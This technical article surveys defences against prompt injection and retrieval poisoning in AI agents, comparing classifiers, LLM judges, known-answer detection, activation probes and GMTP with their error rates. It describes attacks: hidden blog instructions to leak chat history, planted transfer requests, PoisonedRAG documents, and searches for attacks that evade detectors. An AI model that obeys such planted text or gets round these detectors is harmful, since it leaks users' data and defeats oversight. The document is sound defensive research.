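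LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents, combines Prompt Guard 2 with a larger language model that checks the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. In one of Chennabasappa and colleagues' examples, a travel-planning agent reads a blog with hidden instructions to leak the user's chat history. If Prompt Guard detects the instructions, the application drops the page. Otherwise, the reasoning check can stop the agent when it starts summarising the chat instead of planning a trip.

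### Classifiers for agent inputs

Early classifiers were trained mainly on prompts and prose, but tool outputs often look like database records, with field names, identifiers and short status messages. Three detectors from 2026 target agent inputs. Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data from public datasets, five of which contain injections planted in documents or tool responses. The script removes any text that also appears in the detector's evaluation sets. Sheltron adds tokens to its input to mark the text's role and source. Wolf Defender's developers have not published its training data, so outsiders can't check how much that data resembles a given test.

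| Detector | Parameters | Tokens read at once | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 184 million | 512 | 76,755 texts, mostly public datasets |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 279 or 71 million | 512 | Meta's mix of harmless and malicious texts |
| Sheltron | 68 million | 1,024 | Includes agent inputs |
| Wolf Defender | 308 million | 2,048 | Not public |
| Horizon-Labs | 308 million | 2,048 | Public datasets, including planted injections |

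Sheltron's documentation also specifies overlapping windows for longer texts, so a boundary is less likely to cut an attack in half. The other two can read about four times as much text at once as PIGuard. Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks in both of Liu's sets of simulated tool outputs. Liu found no overlap between its agent data and the attacks in his tests, so he credits the form of its training inputs.

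### What the text leaves out

Mozilla.ai's documentation for *PIGuard* lists the expected input as "prompt-only text". A classifier used this way has no information about who wrote the text or what the user asked for, and sometimes whether a text is an attack depends only on those facts.

An email might say, "Please send the updated price list to everyone on the distribution list." If the email is from a user's manager and the user has asked an assistant to deal with the requests in it, sending the list is part of the task. If the email is from a stranger and the user has asked for a summary of the day's messages, an assistant that sends the list is following an outsider's instruction rather than the user's.

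The classifier receives the same tokens both times, so it returns the same score. At best, that score is the share of that sentence's appearances that are attacks. If the sentence appears 1,000 times and two are attacks, the classifier can flag all 1,000 or none. More training data or a larger model won't help, because the missing information isn't in the text. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a detector that looks for instructions in untrusted data, says that its detector may flag harmless instructions that belong there, and that the line between these and malicious ones is often ambiguous.

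A detector may also need access to the developer's rules. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may only discuss recipes. Asking it for a reason to recycle breaks its rules, but a detector that can't see those rules has no way to tell, because any general chatbot would answer the same request.

Some classifiers do read part of the context. PromptShield reads the application's instruction along with the data. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report in *CAPTURE* that training a detector on context-aware examples led to far fewer misses and false alarms, at least on their own datasets. Sheltron's false alarm rate on one of Liu's sets of harmless tool outputs fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labeled the text as a tool result instead of using Sheltron's generic source label. But the rate rose to 69.7% when Liu also gave it the user's request. Sheltron's documentation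 doesn't describe including the request, so the model may never have trained on such inputs.

A team can also use some of the missing information outside the classifier. The application can usually identify which tool returned a text, and often whether an email came from a colleague or a stranger, so the team can set a stricter threshold for emails from strangers. It is harder to set thresholds based on the user's request, because the request changes with every task.

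## Language models used as judges

An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is an attack. It needs no special training, and it can read the user's request alongside the suspicious text, which most small classifiers can't do. However, each check is slower and usually costs more than one by a small classifier.

### Comparing the text with the request

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, one piece of untrusted text and a question, such as whether the text contains instructions for the assistant that go beyond the user's request. For the price-list email in the previous section, the judge should answer yes if the user wanted a summary of the day's messages. It should answer no if the user told the assistant to deal with a manager's requests and the application states in the prompt that the manager sent the email.

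This advantage shrinks when the request is vague. A user who tells an assistant to "handle my inbox" has approved almost any instruction an email might contain, so the judge has little to compare the email with.

Anthropic recommends that the judge return its verdict in a fixed format that the application's code can act on. But a plain yes or no gives the team no threshold to adjust. To get a score, the application can use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token just before it answers. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.12, "no" has 0.84, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.04. Then:

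score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.12 / 0.96 = 0.125

The model would most likely write "no", but an application with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the text. The score is not a reliable estimate of the chance of an attack, so the team still has to set the threshold using its own harmless traffic.

Some hosted models don't return these probabilities. When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model writes "yes" or "no", so the score is close to 0 or 1. IBM's Granite Guardian models, which judge text against criteria that the developer can write, can run with or without such reasoning.

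### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to remove injections from text instead of blocking the text. The judge, an off-the-shelf model, checks each tool output and copies out any injection it finds. The copy may differ slightly from the original in spacing or punctuation, so a program searches the output for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the match. The agent then continues with the remaining text.

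Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 scenarios. They ran each scenario with four well-known styles of attack, using GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, and counted the attacker's goal as reached if any of the four styles worked.

| Defence | FPR | Detection rate | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
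|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 84.3% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 28.4% | 78.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |

With any of the three newer models, PromptArmor did far better than the classifier, and agents completed more of their users' tasks than with no defence. But the harmless outputs all come from the same 97 tasks, so the false-positive rate of 0.07% was measured on text with little variety. GPT-4.1's rate of 0.56% is also about eleven times the limit for the invented assistant in the section on false alarms. A team that receives only a verdict can't lower that rate by adjusting the threshold.

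When PromptArmor raises a false alarm, it deletes a harmless passage and lets the task continue. This disrupts the user less than stopping the task would, but the error is harder to notice. For example, someone reading a summary of a contract may never learn that PromptArmor deleted a clause before the summary was written.

AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so the judge's training data could have included it. To check, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each sample and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% were similar enough to count as memorised. Word-for-word recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for the judge's performance, but the model could still have learned the attack styles, which are common on the web.

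They also ran a program that searches for successful attacks, first against undefended agents and then against agents protected by PromptArmor. The judge missed 4.9% of the attacks from the first search and 2.3% of those from the second, although attack success rose slightly, from zero to 0.3%. Attacks adapted to a detector should evade it more often, so the lower miss rate suggests that the second search was weak and is poor evidence that PromptArmor would withstand a skilled attacker.

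### How much depends on the question

When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to look for prompt injection without defining the term, it flagged only 0.06% of harmless outputs but missed 60% of attacks. The model could not explain what prompt injection was, so the researchers added a definition. The miss rate fell to 15.7%, but the false alarm rate rose to 11.2%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did equally well with different prompts.

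Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *DataSentinel* when they simply asked Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, whether each text contained injected instructions. It answered yes for between 89% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the type of text. Shi and colleagues blame older models and careless prompts for the common belief that an off-the-shelf model makes a bad judge. Their results support this, though size matters too. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters failed as a judge, while the 32-billion-parameter version came close to GPT-4.1.

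The experiments vary the model and the wording, but don't compare judges that see the user's request with judges that don't, so they can't show how much knowing the task helps. The argument that it helps is sound for cases like the price list, but AgentDojo's four attack styles are a weak test of it because they mostly rely on stock phrases and headings, which a judge could recognise without knowing the task.

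A judge can also be accurate at detecting instructions but miss other kinds of manipulation. In Zhang and colleagues' test on resumes, PromptArmor raised only about five false alarms among 9,900 harmless resumes, but it missed nearly all the hidden text because most of it contained no instruction. To catch hidden lists of skills, a recruiter would have to ask the judge whether the resume contains text that a human reader can't see. The judge would then need the document's formatting, because the extracted text doesn't show which letters were white.

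The judge also reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to influence its verdict.

### Known-answer detection

*Known-answer detection* uses a model's vulnerability to injection as the test. The application picks a random string, such as seven letters, and asks a model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. If the text is clean, the model should repeat the string. If the text contains an instruction and the model follows that instead, the reply will not contain the string, and the detector flags the text. Even an attacker who knows the method does not know the string.

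With ordinary Mistral-7B, this method flagged 1% to 10% of Liu and colleagues' clean texts, depending on the type of text. It missed 0% to 21% of attacks optimised by a program, depending on the attacker's task. The same model did far worse when Liu and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer.

Known-answer detection works only if the model follows the injected instruction. A model that resists injection well will repeat the string as asked and miss the attack, so making models more resistant makes them worse detectors. The method ignores the user's request, so it would give the price-list email the same result whoever sent it. It also treats every failure to repeat the string as an attack, even if the model failed only because the document was long or oddly formatted.

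### DataSentinel's training

Liu and colleagues' detector, DataSentinel, is a model fine-tuned to be more vulnerable to injection, which makes it more likely to omit the secret string from its output when it reads an attack. It is trained against a simulated attacker.

Let L(x) be −log of the probability that the detector repeats the string after reading text x. Let A(x) be the equivalent loss for the application's own model carrying out the attacker's task, so A is small when the attack works. Training looks for the detector that minimises:

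average over attacks of max [−L(x′) − α·A(x′)] + β · average over clean texts of L(x)

The maximum represents the simulated attacker, which searches for an attack text x′ that makes both losses small, so that the detector repeats the string and the application still carries out the attack. The detector's training then raises L on those attack texts and lowers it on clean ones. The weights α and β, both set to 1, balance the goals. This is called *minimax* training because one side minimises what the other maximises.

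In practice, the two sides take turns. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds, using 500 short news texts as training data. To save computation, they let the simulated attacker change only a small part of each text.

DataSentinel raised one false alarm in 700 clean texts, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.7%. Across 35,700 attack texts made with nine methods, it missed none of the simpler attacks and at most 7% of the optimised ones for any combination of tasks. When attackers knew everything about the detector except the string, it missed at most 6% of attacks, except when the application's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text, where it missed 87%. In that case the attacker can change the answer through wording alone, without including an instruction for the detector to find.

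Later tests found much higher error rates:

| Test | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' own tests | 0.1% | 93% to 100% |
| Shi and colleagues, on AgentDojo | 0.10% | 51% |
| Zhang and colleagues, on resumes | about 97% | 87% |

The resume figure for harmless texts follows from the detector's 0.9% precision in that test. On AgentDojo, attackers still reached 38.6% of their goals with DataSentinel in place. Three of DataSentinel's five authors also worked on PromptArmor, which looks better by comparison, so the AgentDojo test is not independent. However, they were also publishing a poor result for their own earlier detector.

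DataSentinel failed in opposite ways in the two later tests, missing half the attacks in tool outputs and flagging nearly every resume. This is probably because its training and original tests used short texts, mostly sentences and brief messages, with the injection at the end. A resume is much longer, and an injection in a tool output can sit in the middle of a record. The published method has no threshold to adjust, and a single threshold couldn't correct both failures.

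### Latency and cost

A DataSentinel check with Mistral-7B took about 1.6 seconds on a single graphics card. A 1-billion-parameter version took 0.7 seconds, with similar accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests. They call the delay minor because the application's own model took 15.3 seconds per task. But an agent that reads ten tool outputs in sequence would wait about 16 seconds for the larger detector. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model processes 512 tokens in less than a tenth of a second, though on different hardware.

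Training DataSentinel took three hours on one GPU, at a rental price of $0.90, but the main expense is the repeated checks. Wang and colleagues nevertheless put it among the detectors that often need considerable computing resources and data.

Shi and colleagues don't report latency or token counts for PromptArmor, but a team can estimate what a judge would cost. Suppose the invented assistant's 200,000 daily outputs average 1,000 tokens, and the judge's question and the user's request add 300 tokens to each. The judge would then read 260 million tokens a day. PromptQL's *What Is Jev AI?* lists prices for leading language models from $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, so reading alone would cost between $52 and $2,600 a day, and a judge that writes out its reasoning would cost more. The $2,600 figure is already more than the $2,000 a day that a perfect detector would save.

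Reusing verdicts can reduce the cost of running a judge. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a product whose input judge checks each unique user message once. Reuse saves less with a task-aware judge, because a verdict on a document for one request may be wrong for another. A team can also reserve a slow judge for borderline cases, as hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* suggests.

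### Decision models

In September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, a *decision model*. It reads a text and a set of questions and returns a probability for each allowed answer without generating text, so the application gets the yes/no score directly. According to PromptQL, whose maker integrates Jev into its own product, a request typically takes 70 to 500 milliseconds, and input costs $0.042 per million tokens. Screening the assistant's outputs would cost about $11 a day.

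Evidence on prompt injection is thin. *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence*, a newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, reports an engineer's test of Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect injections. Jev gave answers with a probability of at least 90% in 41% of the cases, and all of those answers were correct. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.7%. An application that accepted only those answers would need another check for the other 59% of cases.

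The same engineer used Jev to decide whether shell commands were safe to run. Splitting one vague question into several narrow ones and combining the answers in code cut the false-positive rate from 14.5% to 1.8%. The test had only 130 commands, so 1.8% is at most two false alarms. The order of the allowed answers can also matter. In Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline*, reordering them for banking queries changed 4 of 60 answers from Laya, an open decision model, and none from Jev.

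Cheap models can also perform poorly when nearly all alarms must be correct. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email-security company Abnormal tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails, including phishing and scams. With the threshold set so that 99% of alarms were correct, every open model that Abnormal hosted itself caught only a small fraction of the attacks. OpenAI's decision service caught most of the attacks that a leading language model caught, at a fraction of the cost. These attacks targeted people, so the results may not apply to prompt injections.

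The InjecAgent test didn't include a conventional classifier for comparison. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's own conventional guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat, which makes software for running AI systems, published the comparison on 2 October 2026. Misiura works on the company's TrustyAI team, whose guardrail software is the subject of *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem). Red Hat therefore has a stake in the outcome, and a team choosing between the two should repeat the comparison on its own tool outputs.

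## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. The application's own model already produces these activations when it processes a text, so a probe can check the text without the extra model pass that an LLM judge requires.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images, each list has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe takes the list h from one layer and one token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

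score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, and their weights were 2, −0.5 and 1, the weighted sum plus a constant of −1 would be 1.7, and the score would be 0.85.

Kale and Vishwanath use the hidden state of the last token before the agent's reply. By then the model has read the user's request and the new tool output, so the hidden state can reflect how the two relate. A probe could therefore score the price-list email differently depending on what the user asked for, which a classifier that reads only the email cannot do.

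To train a probe, a team runs the model over labelled examples, saves the hidden states and fits the probe's weights to them. The fitting can take a few seconds on an ordinary processor. When the probe is in use, it adds a few thousand multiplications to the billions the model already does to read the input.

However, the team needs access to the hidden states, which it has if it runs an open model on its own machines. A customer of a hosted model usually gets only text and perhaps token probabilities, so only the provider can run a probe. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so a team that changes models has to train a new probe.

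### Other signals inside the model

TaskTracker, a detector from 2025, subtracts the model's activations before it reads a tool output from its activations afterward. This removes some of the information specific to the conversation. A trained classifier then uses the difference to predict whether an injected instruction caused the change.

Attention Tracker, also from 2025, uses *attention*, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. In some heads, attention shifts from the original instruction to an injected one. Attention Tracker finds these heads in advance with a simple test attack, averages the attention they give to the original instruction, and flags the text if the average is too low.

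Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlignSentinel* that such detectors treat any instruction as an attack. For example, a grammar tool may advise a writing assistant to simplify long sentences, which is an instruction but also part of the task. AlignSentinel therefore sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. It pairs every token of the suspicious text with every token of the higher-priority instruction and records the attention between them in every head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair has 1,024 attention values. The better of two versions passes each pair's values through a small neural network, averages the results and classifies the average.

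PVDetector looks for requests that break an assistant's own rules. Wang and colleagues gave the recipe assistant 30 pairs of questions, each with one question it may answer and one it may not. At each layer they subtracted the hidden state for the permitted question from the hidden state for the forbidden one, and averaged the differences to get a direction v. The score of a new request is:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

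This is a linear probe with no constant term, and its weights come from subtraction instead of training. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate forbidden requests from permitted ones. Attacks lowered the scores of forbidden requests, but they stayed well above those of permitted ones. When Wang and colleagues translated the direction into words, they got "sorry", "cannot" and "irrelevant", so the direction may partly measure how inclined the model is to refuse.

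| Detector | Signal | Tested by | FPR | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | Change in activations after reading | Jia and colleagues | 1% to 37% | 10% to 39% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the original instruction in selected heads | Jia and colleagues | 1% to 15% | 1% to 49% |
| Attention Tracker | The same | Wang and colleagues | 0.7% to 3.1% | 0% to 27% |
| AlignSentinel | Attention between text and instruction in all heads | Jia and colleagues | At most 1% | At most 2% |
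| PVDetector | Hidden state along the rule-breaking direction | Wang and colleagues | 0.3% to 2.7% | 0% to 0.3% |

In each of these tests, the testers' own detector performed best. Jia and colleagues measured detection of instructions planted in tool outputs across eight kinds of application, while Wang and colleagues measured detection of users trying to get the recipe assistant to leave its role. PVDetector's near-zero miss rate is therefore no evidence that it would catch an injection in an email.

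Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary DeBERTa text classifier on AlignSentinel's training data. In tests with instructions planted in tool outputs, it flagged an average of 0.6% of harmless outputs and missed 5% of attacks, while Prompt Guard 2, which they did not retrain, missed 89%. So most of AlignSentinel's lead over Prompt Guard 2 probably comes from training on similar examples. The attention signal made more difference in their tests of direct injection, where the DeBERTa classifier flagged 13% of harmless inputs and missed 17% of attacks, and AlignSentinel made almost no errors. In those tests an instruction counts as an attack if it contradicts a rule in the system prompt, which the DeBERTa classifier didn't read. A text classifier that reads both the system prompt and the input might close the gap, but Jia and colleagues didn't test one.

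AlignSentinel made more errors on an older public benchmark. Depending on the model, it flagged up to 6% of harmless texts and missed up to 5% of attacks.

PVDetector's false-alarm test was easier than live traffic because Wang and colleagues dropped every permitted question that the assistant had refused, and those questions are the most likely to resemble rule-breaking. Even so, for one model, a threshold set to flag at most 1% of 100 harmless questions flagged 2.7% of the rest. The direction also has to match the assistant. When they used the direction from a trip-planning assistant on the recipe assistant, PVDetector missed up to 27% of one kind of attack.

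### A probe that detected banners

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used an agent that works from screenshots of web pages. They added a banner with hostile instructions to one step of each of 80 recorded tasks and trained a linear probe to separate steps with a banner from steps without one. On 20 held-out tasks, the probe had an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.998.

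They then replaced the banner's text and kept its position, font and colour. The probe again separated gibberish banners from ordinary steps with an AUC of 0.998, but it scored 0.489, about the same as guessing, at ranking hostile banners above gibberish ones. When the banner contained harmless instructions, such as a web page might show, the probe still scored 0.993 against ordinary steps, though it tended to rank hostile banners higher (0.718). It almost always ranked hostile banners above blank coloured rectangles (0.990). The probe had mostly learned to detect writing in a banner, and an agent that browses the web will see many harmless banners.

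Li and colleagues also planted instructions in page text and tool outputs. On these attacks the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier that used four facts about each step, including the length of the prompt, scored 1.000. One of the four was how much longer the prompt was than in the same step without the attack. This difference is zero for every harmless step by construction, so the perfect score results from a flaw in the test. The classifier also couldn't be used on live traffic, which has no attack-free version of each step for comparison.

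The study covers one model and 20 test tasks. The 95% interval for the gibberish comparison runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so some sensitivity to meaning is still possible.

### Position and length

Kale and Vishwanath found the same problem in text-only agents in October 2026, with far more data. They ran six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on AgentDojo's four simulated applications. Each model completed about 23,000 runs, which covered every combination of user task and attacker task in six styles of attack, as well as runs without an attack.

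The usual way to test a probe on such data is to have it score each point in an attacked run where the agent is about to act. A point is positive if the agent has just read injected text, and all other points in the run, before or after the injection, are negative. Positives and negatives therefore come from different places in the conversation, and positives usually follow longer tool outputs.

To measure how well position and length alone predict the label, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that use neither the model's internals nor the content of the text. Four give the position in the conversation, and three measure the length of the prompt and the tool outputs. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for probes that read the model's activations. Position alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. Testing on held-out data, even on whole held-out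 datasets, reveals such a shortcut only if the shortcut is absent from that data.

### Clean twins and harmless look-alikes

A fairer test keeps the position fixed and changes only the injected text. In one of Kale and Vishwanath's examples, a user asks a banking agent to pay the December bill, and the agent opens the file:

| Test case | What the agent reads in the file | Should the probe flag it? |
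|---|---|---|
| Real attack | The bill and a formatted message, signed in the user's name, that asks for a transfer to the attacker's account | Yes |
| Clean twin | The bill alone | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The bill and the same formatted message, which now says that a planning meeting has moved to Friday | No |
| Plain-text attack | The bill and the request for a transfer, without the formatting | Yes |
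| Harmless instruction | The bill and a sentence asking the reader to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

A *clean twin* is the same point in the same task without the injection, so a probe that flags it is reacting to the point in the conversation. A *harmless look-alike* is a harmless notice in the injection's formatting, so a probe that flags it is reacting to the formatting.

The seven-number baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when it had to separate attacks from their clean twins. The standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about the injection itself. But at the default threshold of 0.5, they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes.

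Kale and Vishwanath then added twins, look-alikes, plain-text attacks and other points from attack-free runs to the training data. They also switched to a different linear classifier, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so they trained this classifier on the old data as well to separate the two effects. The medians for new tasks in applications that the probes had trained on were:

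| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| New classifier, old data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 91% |
| New classifier, added data | 17% | 11% | 33% | 95% |

The false-alarm columns use the default threshold. The last column covers attacks that the agent obeyed. It uses a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

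The new classifier accounted for 12 points of the 16-point rise in the share of successful attacks flagged. Adding the data raised the share by another four points, but this further improvement was statistically clear for only one of the six models. The added data had a much larger effect on false alarms. At the stricter threshold, the new classifier alone flagged 44% of look-alikes, compared with 2% after the data was added.

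Each kind of harmless example mainly reduced alarms on its own kind. Adding only twins cut alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left alarms on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. The harmless examples also had to come from the same points as the attacks, because the same number from other points cut alarms on twins only to 45%. A team can get suitable examples by running its own agent through the same tasks with and without planted text. A probe for poisoned memories would need similar pairs.

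The added look-alikes all had the formatting of one attack style. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other styles, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% without the added data.

### New applications

Results were weaker when the probes were trained on two applications and tested on the other two. The improved probe still raised few false alarms, with a median of 6% on clean twins and 10% on look-alikes. But at the default threshold it caught a median of only 58% of plain-text attacks, against 95% for the standard probe. At the stricter threshold, the median share of successful attacks flagged was 82% for the improved probe and 80% for the standard probe. Results varied widely between models. The improved probe was 35 points better for Gemma-4-31B and 16 points worse for gpt-oss-20b.

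If a team sets the threshold on normal traffic from the new application, the standard probe flags 87% of successful attacks, while the probe trained with the added data flags 74%. Most clean twins fall below a threshold that flags only 1% of normal outputs, which hides much of the standard probe's weakness. A team that can calibrate on its own logs may therefore gain little from the added data, unless its traffic contains many harmless instructions.

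Many of the missed attacks would have failed anyway. With Qwen3-8B, the agent followed 7% of the attacks that the improved probe missed in new applications, compared with 21% of those it caught. Agents followed missed attacks less often than caught ones with four of the six models.

### What the second checks cost

Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs per million each probe would send for a second check if 1% of outputs carried an attack:

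| Setting and threshold | Standard probe | New classifier, old data | New classifier, added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications, default | 315,000 | 211,000 | 74,000 |
| Familiar applications, stricter | 20,000 | 45,000 | 21,000 |
| New applications, stricter | 60,000 | 42,000 | 37,000 |

At one second per check, checking outputs at the default threshold takes 88 hours per million outputs with the standard probe and 21 hours with the improved one. The stricter threshold saves more time than the better probe does, but it can flag more than the intended 1% of normal outputs. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the improved probe flagged 11% of normal outputs in familiar applications.

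These rates are much too high for a probe that blocks text on its own, since the invented assistant in the section on false alarms can tolerate a rate of only 0.05%. A probe could still save a lot of money as a first filter. If it flagged 21,000 of every million checks, the assistant would send about 4,200 of its 200,000 daily outputs to a judge, and the cost of the judge's reading would fall from between $52 and $2,600 a day to between about $1 and $55. Attacks that the probe missed would not reach the judge.

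A simple text filter may do this job as well. Kale and Vishwanath trained one on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output, with the same added data. In familiar applications, it beat the probe on three measures: it flagged 8% of clean twins, 4% of look-alikes and, at the stricter threshold, every successful attack for the median model. It caught fewer plain-text attacks (85% against 96%). In new applications, it flagged only 38% of successful attacks, but resetting its threshold on local traffic raised this to 87%. Part of its success may come from AgentDojo's reuse of one attacker account per application, because a word counter can memorise an account number. Still, such a filter is worth trying before building a probe, especially for a team that can't access the model's hidden states.

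### Attacks on the probe and probes in products

An attacker who knows about a probe can search for wording that keeps the hidden state looking harmless. Kale and Vishwanath cite research on such attacks but did not test any. Attackers can also download the open models that suit probes and practise on them.

Jia and colleagues searched for attacks that would both control the model and evade AlignSentinel. AlignSentinel's miss rate rose from 0% to 5–8%, but the attacks' success rate against an undefended model fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. Wang and colleagues ran a similar search against PVDetector on 50 forbidden requests, and the detector missed none. Both results suggest that evading the detector weakens the attack. However, Jia and colleagues' search took only 50 steps per attack, and zero misses in 50 requests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%.

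Anthropic screens tool outputs with prompt-injection probes in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath, who cite section 5.2 of the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model). They give no detection or false-alarm rates for these probes.

Anthropic's results for an earlier model cover several defences together. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without the company's Auto Mode and 0% of the time with it. Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder describes the scan as happening before the model processes the data, which is too early for a probe on that model's own hidden states, so the 0% figure is not evidence for probes.

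## Finding poisoned documents by their wording and their neighbours

Detectors that look for injected instructions can miss a poisoned document that contains only a false statement. Other detectors check either a document's wording or its similarity to the documents retrieved with it for signs of how it got into the model's context.

### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024, plants documents to make a RAG application give a chosen answer to a chosen question. It works only if the application retrieves the planted documents for that question and those documents then change the answer. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

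Many RAG applications use a *retriever*, a small model that turns the question and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings. Let s(q, d) be the similarity between the embeddings of question q and document d. The application fetches the k documents with the highest similarity, so a plant p in the collection D meets the retrieval condition if:

(number of documents d in D for which s(q, d) > s(q, p)) < k

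With k = 5, a planted document is retrieved only if at most four others outrank it. The generation condition is that G(q, R), the model's answer to query q, is the one the attacker wants, where R is the set of retrieved documents, including planted ones.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, reran PoisonedRAG on 200 questions, with five planted documents per question and ten documents retrieved for each. With Contriever, an open retriever, all 1,000 plants reached the top ten. Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, gave the attacker's answer 84.5% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia. Some later models are harder to mislead. When Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, put five plants among ten documents, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 23% to 40% of questions, depending on the data set, and Llama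 2 13B gave it for 77% to 87%.

To work, a poisoned document must be retrieved for the target question and then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Meeting either condition can leave traces. Attackers often add words to a poisoned document to make it more similar to the question, and these words can look out of place. They also tend to plant several documents that repeat the same false answer, which makes the documents resemble each other. Measuring how much a document changes the answer tests the second condition directly, but requires extra runs of the model.

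### Perplexity and overlap with the question

A perplexity filter, which flags text that is hard to predict, catches only some kinds of planted document. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, ordinary documents had an average perplexity of 143, while planted documents that a search program optimised for Contriever averaged 989. But planted documents that repeated the question averaged 119, and those paraphrased by a specially trained language model averaged 74. Both kinds are more predictable on average than ordinary documents, so a filter that caught them would also remove most of the collection.

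Kim and colleagues removed every document with a perplexity above 200. This caught at least 99.6% of the documents planted by PoisonedRAG. Against Adversarial Decoding, an attack that favours natural wording, it caught between 2% and 87%, depending on the retriever and the data set. They also tested a filter that removes documents with unusually long embedding vectors. It caught every document planted by PoisonedRAG when the retriever was Contriever, but at most 2% when it was DPR.

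An overlap filter could instead flag documents that repeat too much of the question. A simple version would calculate the share of the question's words that appear in the document, which is 100% both for a planted document that copies the question and for a legitimate help page that uses it as a heading. The planted documents with a perplexity of 74 would probably pass, because Pathmanathan and colleagues trained their paraphrasing model to avoid the question's wording. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues tested an overlap filter, so a team would have to measure the filter's error rates on its own documents.

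### GMTP

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) looks for words that raise a document's similarity to the question but don't fit the surrounding text. It checks each retrieved document in five steps:

1. For each token t, with embedding e_t, it computes g_t = ‖∂s(q, d)/∂e_t‖. A large g_t means that a small change to the token would change the similarity a lot.
2. It selects the tokens with above-average g_t, up to a maximum of ten.
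3. It hides each selected token in turn and uses BERT, an encoder trained to fill in missing words, to get the probability of the original token.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities to get the document's P-score.
5. It removes the document if the P-score is below a threshold τ, and the next document in the ranking takes its place.

The threshold τ is λ times the average P-score of 1,000 documents known to be relevant, with λ set to 0.1. For Natural Questions with DPR, that average is 0.225, so τ is about 0.023. The documents planted by PoisonedRAG had an average P-score of 0.0002. Using five tokens instead of one protects legitimate documents that contain one or two rare names that BERT can't predict.

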